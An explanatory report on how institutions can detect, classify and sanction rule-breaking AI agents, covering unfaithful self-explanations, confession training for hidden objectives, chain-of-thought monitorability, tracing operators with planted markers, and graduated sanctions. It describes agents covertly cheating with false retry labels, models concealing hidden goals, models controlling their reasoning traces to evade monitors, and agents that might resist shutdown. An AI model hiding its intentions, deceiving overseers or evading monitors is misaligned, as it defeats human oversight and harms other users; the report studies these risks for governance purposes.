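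Language models can also be wrong about themselves. An agent may have sent 400 requests because a phrase in its instructions, "always have the latest data", outweighed the request limit. When asked why, it may say, without intending to mislead, that the replies looked out of date, since that is a common reason for repeating a request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that bias, hallucination or a tendency to please the user may lead models to give coherent but misleading reasons. The paper also points out that explanations can vary between runs, as answers do, so a service that asks only once may get just one of several possible explanations.

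Models can give mistaken explanations even when researchers do nothing to induce them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard benchmarks without planting hints or biasing instructions. An explanation may be unfaithful if a model gives the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and changes its reasoning to support it each time. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

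The most useful measurements for an institution come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that an accurate explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make and explain yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, and in most of the datasets the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features.

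The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

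An explanation can help predict behavior without describing the model's internal process, so this result doesn't refute the doubts about introspection. But prediction may be enough for the data service, which can use an agent's explanation if it helps predict whether the agent will exceed the limit again.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the stated principle cannot explain both choices.

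Mayne and colleagues checked whether such failures looked like concealment. If models were hiding prejudice, misleading explanations should have been more common when a case differed in sex or race. When models predicted someone's income, changing the person's sex, race or age made no difference, but changing their education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely. Education is highly relevant to income, so the models probably had trouble describing how they used an important factor. The moral dilemmas were a partial exception, because misleading explanations were slightly more likely there when the changed feature was tied to social values.

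The models in this study had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so its error rates indicate how often an honest agent might give a wrong account, but they are weak evidence about lying. The best-known recent models gave highly misleading explanations in roughly 6% to 9% of cases. If that rate carried over to excuses, and the service punished every wrong account as a lie, honest agents would face a false-rejection rate close to 10%, even before counting the service's own mistakes. A penalty of 72 would then leave almost no margin in the incentive calculation.

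An institution should therefore apply the extra penalty only when the agent had reason to know its account was false. For example, the courier marked requests as timed out even though it had received replies to them. A wrong account of why it wanted so much data is much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

### Training models to confess

Developers might reduce lying directly by training models to admit what they have done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. Each time, a follow-up asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training set was very small, and none of its 770 examples involved secret goals or rule-breaking.

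The researchers then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 steps. In half the runs, they also gave it a hidden objective and instructed it to keep that objective confidential. For example, when booking travel for a group, it was told to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

Before the training, the model denied having a hidden objective whether or not it had one, so its denials were worthless as evidence. After the training, it nearly always confessed when it had one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden objective, so an admission was strong evidence. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100%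 of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed its hidden objectives as often as before. It also confessed to objectives it had failed to achieve, because it was reporting what it had been instructed to do, not whether it had succeeded. An institution can therefore use a confession as evidence of intent, but not as proof that a breach took place.

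How the service words its question may also matter. Questions about hidden objectives worked best and questions about harm worst. Li and colleagues think this is partly because some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. They also suspect that models avoid calling themselves harmful. The service would probably learn more by asking "Did you have an instruction to get bays before other couriers?" than "Did you harm other users?"

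A further experiment separates lying from sincere error. The researchers chose very hard questions on which the model was consistently wrong and usually gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed the answer. They trained one version to call those answers false, which was correct, and another to call them true, as the model apparently believed. Training against the model's apparent belief mostly eliminated the effect on confessions, and training in line with it restored much of the effect but not all. Honesty in this sense means reporting what the model believes, so even a thoroughly honest agent can give the service a false excuse in good faith.

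The results don't yet show that confessions would work on someone else's agent in a marketplace:

- The hidden objectives stood in the model's instructions. An agent that picked up a goal during training might be unable to describe it.
- The instruction to stay silent was a fairly weak incentive to lie. No model faced a suspension or a lost contract for confessing.
- The trained model became worse at following its operator's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, complying in 61% of cases instead of 72%. Part of its candour may have come from ignoring the order to keep a secret.

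An operator that wants its agent to cheat has no reason to choose a model that confesses. Li and colleagues also had a trained model answer questions about a task that an untrained copy had carried out. This was less reliable than asking a trained model about its own task, but still much better than asking the untrained model. A service could use this method without retraining the agent, but it would need the full record from the operator, including the agent's instructions, and a cheating operator could leave those out.

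Under the procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues, honesty would be a disadvantage. An agent that admits to cheating receives the full penalty of 10, while one that lies and is caught one time in five receives 3.6 on average. Unless institutions reward confessions or punish false excuses, operators of honest models will face larger penalties for the same breach.

### How much reasoning traces reveal

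Many recent models produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text the model generates before it acts or answers. The trace is a more promising source than a later explanation because the model produces it while working on the task, not in response to an accusation. A trace that reads "label these as retries so the service doesn't notice" would settle the case of the covert courier.

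A trace without such a sentence is much weaker evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a readable trace can fail to reflect the model's reasoning. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already chosen. It may need the extra computation that comes with generating text, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the text may carry content that an ordinary reader can't detect. Researchers test for the first problem by checking whether the trace mentions a cue that demonstrably changed the answer, for the second by altering the trace and seeing whether performance drops, and for the third by rewording the trace. No single test covers all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results for a full set of tests.

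A trace can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use a trace to recognise what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. The courier's agent might reason truthfully and at length about how quickly road data goes out of date without mentioning the loading bays.

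Developers' own reports from 2026 suggest that traces are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card (a technical safety report), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that the trace reveals less about the model's misbehaviour in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Better conduct alone would not explain this decrease, because the measure concerns what the trace contains when the model does misbehave.

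OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade them. It also reports no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. These points are less reassuring for a marketplace than for OpenAI's own use of the model, because an operator in a marketplace may have told its agent to evade monitors, as the tests do.

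Other developers report a mixed picture, according to Davies and Bearman:

| Developer | What it reports about recent models |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Monitorability fell substantially with GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without any reasoning trace |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but its traces remain legible and informative |
| Anthropic | Unfaithful reasoning appears consistently in its audits, though less in more powerful models |

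The developers also test how well a model can control the content of its trace when it knows that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in Astra than in two earlier models, and Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon after accounting for the length of the traces. Davies and Bearman consider this ability a likely precondition for deliberate concealment, but they stress that a model that has it may not use it to mislead. The companies use different tests and mostly run them privately, so the results don't support a ranking.

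Most institutions won't see the traces anyway. Developers have reasons to withhold them, since competitors could train models on the traces, which also sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as government bodies, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. A road-data service would probably have to ask the operator, who could choose which traces to hand over.

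An institution should treat an incriminating trace as good evidence of a deliberate breach, but a clean one as only weak evidence of an accident, which becomes weaker as models reveal less. Davies and Bearman cite research showing that training which penalises particular content in a trace can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A marketplace that suspended agents for what their traces contained would give operators a reason to train for innocent-looking traces. It would learn more in the long run by using traces to find causes and basing its sanctions on what the agents did.

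## What response does each kind of violation get, and who bears it?

In the third tier of Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure, the institution applies its enforcement policy to a breach it has already classified. Each kind of breach has its own workflow, which determines what happens to the agent and usually has the institution review something of its own.

| Kind | What happens to the agent | What the institution reviews |
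| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintentional violation | A proportionate response, often a mild one | Its notices, its guidance and the design of its interface |
| Direct disobedience | The sanction set by the policy | Its monitoring |
| Norm exception | No sanction, or a reduced one | Nothing by default, though the breach stays on record |
| Civil disobedience | A sanction, by default | The norm |
| Trolling | A sanction | Its sanctions, but not the norm |

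The road-data service might warn the agent that never saw the new limit, and would start stating the limit in its replies. The covert courier would get the full suspension. The service would then audit why it missed the false retry labels, and might start logging its own timeouts if it wasn't already.

The protester also gets a suspension, but its complaint about small couriers goes to whoever can change the limit. The provocateur's case does not go to them, because a stunt without an argument is no help in deciding whether 100 requests is the right limit. The service may still learn from it that suspensions attract provocateurs.

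Whether a protest can lead to reform depends heavily on how the institution classifies the violation. If a protester refuses to accept a suspension, the institution classifies it as directly disobedient and opens no protest record, even if the limit does shut out small couriers. It would be better to log complaints about a rule separately from the sanction. Cheats would file some of them, but the service could check its own usage data to see whether small couriers run into the limit more often than large ones.

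### What a waiver changes

When the service waives the sanction for the agent with the sick passenger, the waiver covers only that breach. The limit of 100 still applies to every agent, including this one, which will need a new justification if it exceeds the limit again.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* also separates recording a violation from punishing it, in program code. In its example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice misses the deadline, the program marks the obligation as unfulfilled, whatever the reason. A separate rule then creates a fine unless Alice is in an emergency, in which case the failure stays on record without a fine.

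The service could instead write the exception into the norm, as in "at most 100 requests a minute, except in a medical emergency." Slavkovik and colleagues allow for this by listing emergency status among the facts that can decide whether a norm applies. The taxi's agent would then have obeyed the norm and would have nothing to justify. With a waiver, the agent has to give a reason that passes the service's checks, which suits claims that are easy to invent. The service can also tighten its waiver policy after a run of false emergency claims without changing the rule for everyone else.

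The service should publish the grounds on which it grants waivers. If it keeps them secret, an operator that knows only the limit will tell its agent to stop at 100 even as the passenger's condition gets worse, while a competitor that has learned from experience what the service forgives will let its agent continue.

Under the procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues, the taxi company cannot appeal if the service wrongly rejects the taxi's justification. The service could reclassify the case if new evidence arrived, but that helps only if somebody is looking for it.

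Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases offers a model for appeals against sanctions, although he designed it for disputes about content. Under the protocol, a new panel that excludes the original reviewers decides whether a challenged contribution should stay. An institution that used such panels for sanctions would also have to decide whether a sanction applies during the appeal. Keeping a rate limit in force protects other users, but a fine can wait until the panel has decided.

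### Quarantine for broken agents

Mild treatment and clearer notices do little to prevent repeat violations by an agent that is still broken. The faulty retry loop will exceed the limit again at the next timeout, even if its operator understands the rule. Johnson proposes quarantining such agents.

Quarantine can begin when the pattern of an agent's errors suggests a malfunction, or when its operator reports one. The agent still takes part, but its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority review queue. The institution does not count an offence, so a repaired agent can return to full participation. If the operator does not repair it within a set period, the ordinary sanctions begin. Johnson includes the time limit because a permanently broken agent would keep using up reviewers' time.

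Reducing a broken agent's weight can stop its vote from blocking a good contribution. Johnson's protocol multiplies each vote for or against a contribution by the voter's weight, and the contribution passes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and three sound reviewers, each with a weight of 0.6, vote in favour of a good contribution. Their total is 1.8, so it passes. If a broken agent with the same weight votes against it, the total falls to 1.2 and the contribution fails. With the broken agent's weight cut to 0.1, the total is 1.7 and the contribution passes.

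An agent might still lose reputation while in quarantine. Johnson bases reputation on the share of an agent's outcomes that were good, and a vote against the final decision counts as a bad outcome. He states no exception for agents in quarantine. An agent with 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones has a reputation of 0.8. If a fault then makes it cast 100 random votes, and half of them match the final decision, its reputation drops to 130 out of 200, or 0.65. The institution could avoid this by freezing the agent's reputation until the repair.

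The operator of a cheating agent could also report a "fault" each time the institution catches the agent. The time limit ends each quarantine, but Johnson doesn't limit how many quarantines an agent can have. Asking the operator to describe the repair would make a second or third claim of a fault harder to believe.

At the data service, quarantine might mean a hard cap of 100 requests a minute and a week to fix the loop. The length of that period is guesswork, because Johnson's simulation never used the sanctions.

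### The range of sanctions

Institutions can do more than suspend or fine violators. Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions, and purpose is the most useful dimension for choosing a sanction. Most of their examples come from the imagined market for solar power.

| Purpose | Example from the energy market | Equivalent at the road-data service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment | A regulator fines an energy provider 1–5% of its monthly profit | A fine for the covert courier |
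| Incapacitation | The regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days | A temporary suspension |
| Guidance | Neighbours advise the owner of the failed solar panel to have it serviced regularly | A reply that states the limit and how to space requests |
| Enablement | A broker with a good record may trade 24 hours a day instead of eight | A bulk download that lets small couriers stay within the limit |
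| Reward | A factory praises a broker that met its extra demand | A lower fee for operators with clean records |

Incapacitation resembles regimentation, since it makes a violation impossible, but it lasts only for a set period and follows something the agent did.

The other five dimensions describe how a sanction works:

- Its issuer may be formal, such as a regulator, or informal, such as a disappointed customer.
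- Its polarity is positive or negative.
- It may act directly on the target, as a fine does, or indirectly, as a bad rating does when others later avoid the target.
- The party that applies it may direct it at someone else or at itself. Quietly lowering one's own trust in a partner counts as self-directed.
- The target may or may not notice it.

Whether the target notices a sanction matters most for trolls. A public suspension gives a troll the attention it wanted, whereas slowing replies to it without an announcement gives it nothing to show off. But an agent can't learn from a sanction it can't connect with its own behaviour, and an agent wrongly taken for a troll can't contest a penalty it doesn't know about. The service could reduce the second problem by privately telling the agent's operator about the penalty.

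Nardin and colleagues divide the work of sanctioning among five roles. A Detector notices the breach, an Evaluator decides whether to sanction it and how, and an Executor applies any sanction chosen. A Controller follows what happens afterwards, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions. The roles share two stores of information, one holding the official norms and sanctions and the other recording what people did about violations. Comparing the two can show, for example, that the service has waived so many breaches of the limit that the written rule no longer describes its practice.

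One neighbour has had good experiences with the owner of the failed panel and lets the matter go. The other has no experience with her, so he looks up what people usually do in such cases and tells others that she is unreliable. He then checks whether she still finds partners. If she doesn't, he rates the sanction as more effective and values it more highly next time.

This is the wrong measure, because Nardin and colleagues define sanctions by their aim of promoting compliance. Losing partners shows that the sanction hurt her, but it worked only if she now has her panel serviced. A data service should similarly judge a suspension by whether the agent keeps to the limit afterwards.

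### Agents that decide on sanctions

The 2024 work that gave the example of Alice also presents agents that choose sanctions themselves. They follow the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program keeps explicit records of the information it treats as true, its goals and the plans it has committed to. A breach adds a new belief, which can trigger a plan to sanction. The sanctioning agent also takes into account its experience with the offender.

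The case study is a model of a yogurt-bottling plant. One agent runs a filling station, another controls the station's valve, and a third manages the plant. The norm is to fill each bottle with the right amount of the right liquid. If the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the station's agent orders it to correct its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, the station's agent orders the valve to clean itself, because dried residue may be blocking it. After five, the plant agent can stop sending orders to the station or call in a person to repair it.

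Most of these "sanctions" are repairs, and they suit the likely causes well. But the design omits the Controller and Legislator roles, so the agents don't assess whether a sanction helped. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* leaves a trial in the real plant to future work.

The plant also has an advantage over a marketplace, because one organisation controls every agent and can recalibrate any of them. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and distinguish it from two settings in which the agents have less governance in common. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, but none of them can modify another's agent. Open environments have no central authority. The data service is federated, so it can restrict a courier's access but can't recalibrate the courier's agent.

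### Deterrence and containment

A fine deters an agent only if the prospect of paying affects what the agent does. Many agents keep no memory from one session to the next. If the service suspends such an agent on Monday, the agent may start work on Tuesday with no mention of the suspension in its instructions and send 400 requests again.

Johnson therefore wants the institution's own systems to enforce every restriction, whether or not the agent remembers it. He also wants a status page where agents and operators can look up the rules and any sanctions against them. An agent can read the page at the start of each session instead of relying on memory.

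Johnson adds that ignorance of the rules, or of one's own sanctions, is no defence, whereas Slavkovik and colleagues give a milder response to an agent that didn't know the norm. The two positions are compatible if leniency depends on how easy the rule was to find. For example, a service should forgive a breach more readily if it announced a lower limit on an obscure page than if it announced it on the page every agent checks.

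*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that memory alone wouldn't make penalties effective. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examines the usual ways to enforce duties on human agents: ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. An AI agent doesn't value money or freedom by default, and it may not respond to what others think of it. Ending the relationship can be disruptive when a great deal depends on the agent, and some agents may resist being shut down.

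Developers could try to give agents such interests, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it handles someone else's. One that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off, which would weaken one of the main safeguards against it.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. They were developed for human agents who know how to do a job but may prefer to serve themselves. An AI agent often fails because it lacks competence. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate company policy when it meets an unfamiliar case, and a fine would not improve its knowledge of the policy.

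Deterrence can still work through the operator. A courier firm can write into its agent's instructions that a suspension would cost the firm $2,000 a day. The agent may then keep to the limit to serve the firm, even if it has no concern for itself. Companies don't fear prison either, as Kolt acknowledges, but the people who run them can lose money and respond to that.

Containment doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Johnson describes how a rate limit slows harmful behaviour and a suspension restricts the damage an agent can do. Losing reputation contains even an agent that doesn't care about it, because the agent's votes count for less. Guidance doesn't depend on motives either, but an agent without memory needs it in every session, which is a good reason to state the limit in each reply. Punishment and reward will mostly be wasted unless they reach the operator.

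Operators can evade containment by registering a new agent. Johnson's protocol gives newcomers the minimum voting weight and no right to review, so a replacement starts with little influence. Restricting the operator's account would be more direct. If a courier firm runs 20 agents, suspending one removes a twentieth of its capacity for the few minutes it takes to create another, while suspending the account stops all 20.

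### Notifying and tracing operators

Johnson has the institution notify the operator at the higher levels of his sanctions, and the operator can then pause the agent, fix the problem and resume. That seems late for an agent that appears to be broken. Sending a message takes almost no effort, and the operator of the faulty retry loop would want to know about it on the first day.

The data service can send such a message because it knows who registered each access key. Victims elsewhere often don't know who is behind an agent. Chocron and colleagues point to the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its own evaluation, but nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

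Their solution relies on many agents using a model hosted by a vendor that logs what each account sends. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent will read, for example an invented reference code in a support message. When the agent reads the message, it sends the code to the model, and the vendor logs it. The authorised body then asks the vendor to search for the code in its logs from the few minutes around that moment. The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend the account it finds, or pass the result on for a legal investigation.

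A malicious operator can defeat this by rewriting everything before the model sees it. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a certain topic. Each marker is common on its own, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a larger list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

If the vendor requires more properties to match, fewer innocent sessions will match by chance, but operators can evade the test more easily. As a rough illustration, suppose the list has 30 properties, each present in 10% of ordinary sessions independently of the others, and the authorised body picks five. If the vendor requires four of the five, about 5 in 10,000 innocent sessions will match by chance. If it requires three, about 86 will. But an operator that removes a random half of the 30 properties from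 everything its agent reads would escape the stricter test about 84% of the time and the looser one 50%.

The defence against this is to choose properties that the agent needs for its work. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is angry or frightened will be a poor manipulator. The method's value against determined cheats therefore depends on how much worse an agent performs without such information.

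Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations with a language model, left about 180,000 unmarked, and rewrote the human side of others to show up to nine writing patterns from a list of 30. They also marked 10,000 real web pages, compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones, and ran a hacking agent on 15 security challenges. They report that exact codes allow near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to evade it, and that markers based on meaning withstand rewriting. The conversation results are less certain to carry over, since real people may show each pattern more or less often than generated ones.

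The method can't identify operators who run the model on their own machines, and it depends on the vendor being honest and keeping logs. It produces a ranked list of candidate accounts, which gives investigators a lead but not proof. The person using an account may also have stolen it.

### Should operators answer for whatever their agents do?

Sanctions meant to deter have to fall on someone, and the operator is the obvious candidate. It can usually pay a penalty, remember it, and change the agent. If the operator is liable for the agent's conduct whatever the agent intended, it can't avoid sanctions by claiming that the agent came up with the false retry labels on its own.

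Johnson takes this position, and reads the EU's AI Act as making deployers responsible however autonomous their systems are. The provisions Kolt cites from the Act are narrower. They require human oversight and monitoring, which isn't the same as a duty to pay for everything an agent does.

The best argument against holding operators responsible is that many of them have too little control over their agents, and penalties can't make an operator prevent a violation it could neither predict nor detect. Kolt explains that an agent working faster than any person is expensive to monitor, that its actions can be hard to predict, and that people are poorly placed to check a system built to outperform them. Using other AI agents as monitors may help, but they can fail in the same ways.

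The fault may also lie elsewhere, such as with an attacker who planted an instruction in a web page. A flaw in the underlying model may affect thousands of operators, and only the model's developer can correct it for all of them. When a house robot ignores its owner's request for a beer, Slavkovik and colleagues describe the sanction as a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement. Fining the owner would punish the person the robot failed to serve.

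These objections are weaker than they first seem. An operator that can't control every step still chooses whether to deploy the agent, which tools to give it and how much to let it spend. An operator can also recover its losses from the developer it bought from more easily than a stranger can find out which model was at fault.

The operator should always have to stop and repair the agent, because this duty implies no blame and nobody else can do the job as quickly. There is also a good case for making the operator compensate those the agent harmed, provided the operator can recover the money from a developer or attacker who caused the breach. This could still lead to excessive caution, as Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability suggests, so waivers for real emergencies should protect the operator as well as the agent.

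A penalty large enough to deter cheats is far too large for accidents. If the covert courier gains 5 from each breach and the service catches one in five, the penalty has to exceed 25 to make cheating unprofitable. If a fault in another firm's agent delays other users and causes them a loss of 2, charging that firm 25 would make it pay more than twelve times the harm for something it didn't choose. Punishment should therefore depend on what the operator knew and did, including whether it ignored earlier notices or failed to test its agent.

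The duty to repair has little effect if the operator doesn't respond. As a condition of access, the data service could require a contact who responds within a day and a way to pause the agent remotely. It could cut off any agent whose operator provides neither.

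## How are graded sanctions scaled?

Cutting off an agent is the harshest step an institution can take, and few breaches deserve it. Elinor Ostrom's work supports starting with something milder. Ostrom, a political economist, studied how farmers, fishers and herders manage shared resources such as irrigation canals, fishing grounds and pastures. In 1990 she set out eight principles behind arrangements that had lasted for generations. One is graduated sanctions, which *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) summarises as punishing violations according to their seriousness and context. In the communities Ostrom studied, the penalty for a first breach was often surprisingly small.

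She gave two reasons why small penalties work. First, an initial breach is often a mistake, or the act of a reliable person in difficulty, and a heavy fine may turn that person against the arrangement. Second, a small penalty shows that someone is watching. Many people will follow a rule as long as they aren't the only ones following it, and a token fine is enough to reassure them.

The argument about errors applies well to AI agents, since faulty code and missed notices are common. The argument about watching applies less well. Villagers hear about each other's fines, but an agent learns of a penalty only if the institution publishes it and the agent or its operator reads the notice. Agents can also quickly return under a new name, which villagers can't do.

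### Gravity, repetition and culpability

A penalty can rise because the act was worse, because the agent has done it before, or because the agent or its operator is more to blame. These are separate scales, and an institution that leaves one out creates a predictable problem.

If the road-data service ignores gravity and charges the same fine for 110 requests a minute as for 400, an agent that is going to exceed the limit of 100 anyway has no reason to stop at 110. If the service ignores repetition, a rich operator can treat the fine as a subscription fee. If it ignores culpability, the faulty retry loop draws the heaviest penalty, because it might breach the limit 200 times in an afternoon, while the covert courier does so once a week.

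For software, the number of breaches is a poor guide to blame. The service could treat all breaches from one fault as a single breach until the operator has been notified and had time to fix it. After that, breaches are evidence about the operator's conduct.

The three scales could be combined. Gravity would set a base penalty, say 1 for up to 200 requests and 3 for more. Repetition would double it for each earlier deliberate breach. Culpability would determine whether a breach is recorded at all. The courier's third deliberate breach, with 400 requests, would carry a penalty of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and the faulty loop would get a repair notice and no entry in the record.

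### Johnson's ladder

Johnson credits Ostrom for the sanctions in his protocol for shared knowledge bases. They start with a warning and rise to a rate limit, a suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. He assigns a low weight to content violations and a high weight to coordination between agents or abuse of the system, but gives no numbers.

To use invented numbers, the ladder might add 1 point for a content violation and 3 for a coordination violation. The institution warns an agent at 1 point, limits its rate at 3, suspends it at 6 and bans it at 10. An agent that submits one bad contribution gets a warning. An agent that conspires to fix a vote immediately gets a rate limit, and a second conspiracy gets it suspended.

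The sanction an agent receives depends heavily on how long points last. Johnson wants a window wide enough that sporadic errors from a passing malfunction are unlikely to move an agent up the ladder. But if the window is the period over which the institution adds up points, widening it makes this more likely. An agent that makes one minor error every three weeks collects at most two points in a 30-day window and stays at the warning. In a 180-day window it collects eight or nine, and the institution suspends it. A wide window therefore catches slightly unreliable agents as well as agents that space out deliberate violations. Johnson may instead mean a minimum time between steps, which would protect the unreliable agents.

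His protocol contains a second, less visible scale. Each sanction counts as a bad outcome in the agent's reputation score, which determines the roles the agent may hold. Filing disputes requires the highest score, reviewing a lower one, and contributing the lowest. An agent whose score falls therefore loses these rights one at a time, without anyone deciding to punish it. The institution should account for this when it sets the visible penalties, so that it doesn't punish the agent twice for the same violation.

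Johnson's 100-agent simulation tested the protocol but never exercised its graduated sanctions, as he acknowledges, so the results can't show whether the sanctions help, do nothing or cause harm. The simulation measured precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance. Under moderate adversity, precision was 0.826 with the protocol and 0.791 with a simple majority vote. Under stress, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. The gains came from other parts of the protocol. Hiding votes until everyone had voted added 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, and weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress.

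### When does repetition stop paying?

In Harré's simple model of a rising penalty, two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs are years in jail, so lower numbers are better. An institution counts each player's defections, *k*, and adds a penalty of *λk* years whenever that player defects, where *λ* sets how steeply the penalty rises.

| A player's move | Jail time if the other cooperates | Jail time if the other defects |
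| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 + *λk* | 2 + *λk* |

Without the penalty, defecting saves one year whatever the other player does, so cooperating becomes the better move in either case once *λk* exceeds 1.

If *λ* = 0.4 and *k* counts earlier defections, the first defection adds no penalty, the second adds 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. A selfish player defects three times, saves 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 years in total, and then cooperates. A steeper scale reduces the number of defections that benefit the player. With *λ* = 1.1, only the first, which has no penalty, does.

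Given the payoffs, an agent that plans ahead would make its three profitable defections and then stop, because a high count doesn't hurt a player that no longer defects. Harré instead expects such agents, AI systems in particular, to avoid even the lightly punished early defections because these raise later penalties. They would hold back only if something else depended on their record, for example if other players refused to cooperate with known defectors.

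The allowance also applies per identity, so an operator with 20 agents could save 20 × 1.8 = 36 years if each agent has its own counter. A single counter per operator would prevent this, but larger operators would tend to have higher counts, just as a taxi company with 1,000 cars will have more accidents than one with ten. The service would have to compare each operator's count with how much that operator uses it.

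Harré's institution detects every defection, but a real one misses some. Missed breaches weaken a counter in two ways, because the agent is penalized less often and its count grows more slowly. Suppose a breach is worth 5 to the covert courier and *λ* is 5. If the service catches every breach, the third one is already a net loss. If it catches one in five, the expected penalty at a count of *k* is 5*k*/5 = *k*, so cheating becomes a net loss only once the count reaches 6, which takes about 30 breaches on average. If it catches one in ten, the count has to reach 11, which takes about 110 breaches, so halving the detection rate nearly quadruples the number of breaches before cheating becomes a net loss.

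### Forgetting old breaches

If the count never falls, even honest agents eventually face severe punishment. With *λ* = 0.4, an agent that has one accident every 50 rounds would receive 4 extra years for its eleventh accident. Harré suggests letting the count decay exponentially, so that occasional lapses don't count against an agent forever, but he doesn't model this.

A simple version multiplies the count by 0.9 after each round. The agent with an accident every 50 rounds then receives almost no penalty, because its count has fallen close to zero by the next accident. If an agent defects every round, its count rises towards 9 and its penalty towards 3.6 years, so constant defection is still a losing strategy.

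If the count decays faster, the penalty can stay too small to deter a constant defector. At a factor of 0.7, that agent's count levels off at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The penalty is then 0.93 years, less than the year that defecting saves, so the agent always gains by defecting. In general, to prevent this, the share of the count kept each round has to exceed 1/(1 + *λ*), which is about 0.71 here.

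Even with a decay rate of 0.9, an agent can gain by spacing out its defections. If it defects every sixth round, it faces a penalty of about 0.45 years each time and keeps a net saving of 0.55 years. No other regular interval saves it more per round. Its record looks like that of an honest but somewhat unreliable agent. A better choice of decay rate won't distinguish the two, but evidence about the cause of each breach might.

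Johnson's reputation protocol also discounts old outcomes, but it discounts good and bad ones equally, so an idle agent keeps the same score. Its old record then carries less weight against whatever it does next. An agent with 60 good outcomes and 40 bad ones has a score of 0.6. After 100 idle rounds at the decay rate Johnson used in his simulation, those outcomes count as about 22 and 15. If the agent then produces 40 good outcomes, its score rises to 0.81, compared with 0.71 without decay. An agent therefore has to behave well to improve its score, whereas with a decaying counter it only has to wait. Johnson's version seems safer where cheats might pause between attempts.

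### Revising sanctions while the system runs

Somebody still has to choose *λ*, or the rungs of the ladder. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose to find the right level by observation. Their test case is a simulated two-lane ring road. One norm sets a speed limit and another a minimum distance between cars. The city council wants short trips and few halted cars. The method runs in a loop:

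1. A monitor records whether drivers obey each norm and whether the council's goals are met, separately for each context, such as heavy traffic or an obstacle on the road.
2. A Bayesian network, which is a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another, learns from these records how likely the goals are when drivers obey a norm and when they break it.
3. If the goals fail too often, a strategy suggests more or fewer violations of each norm in the worst context.
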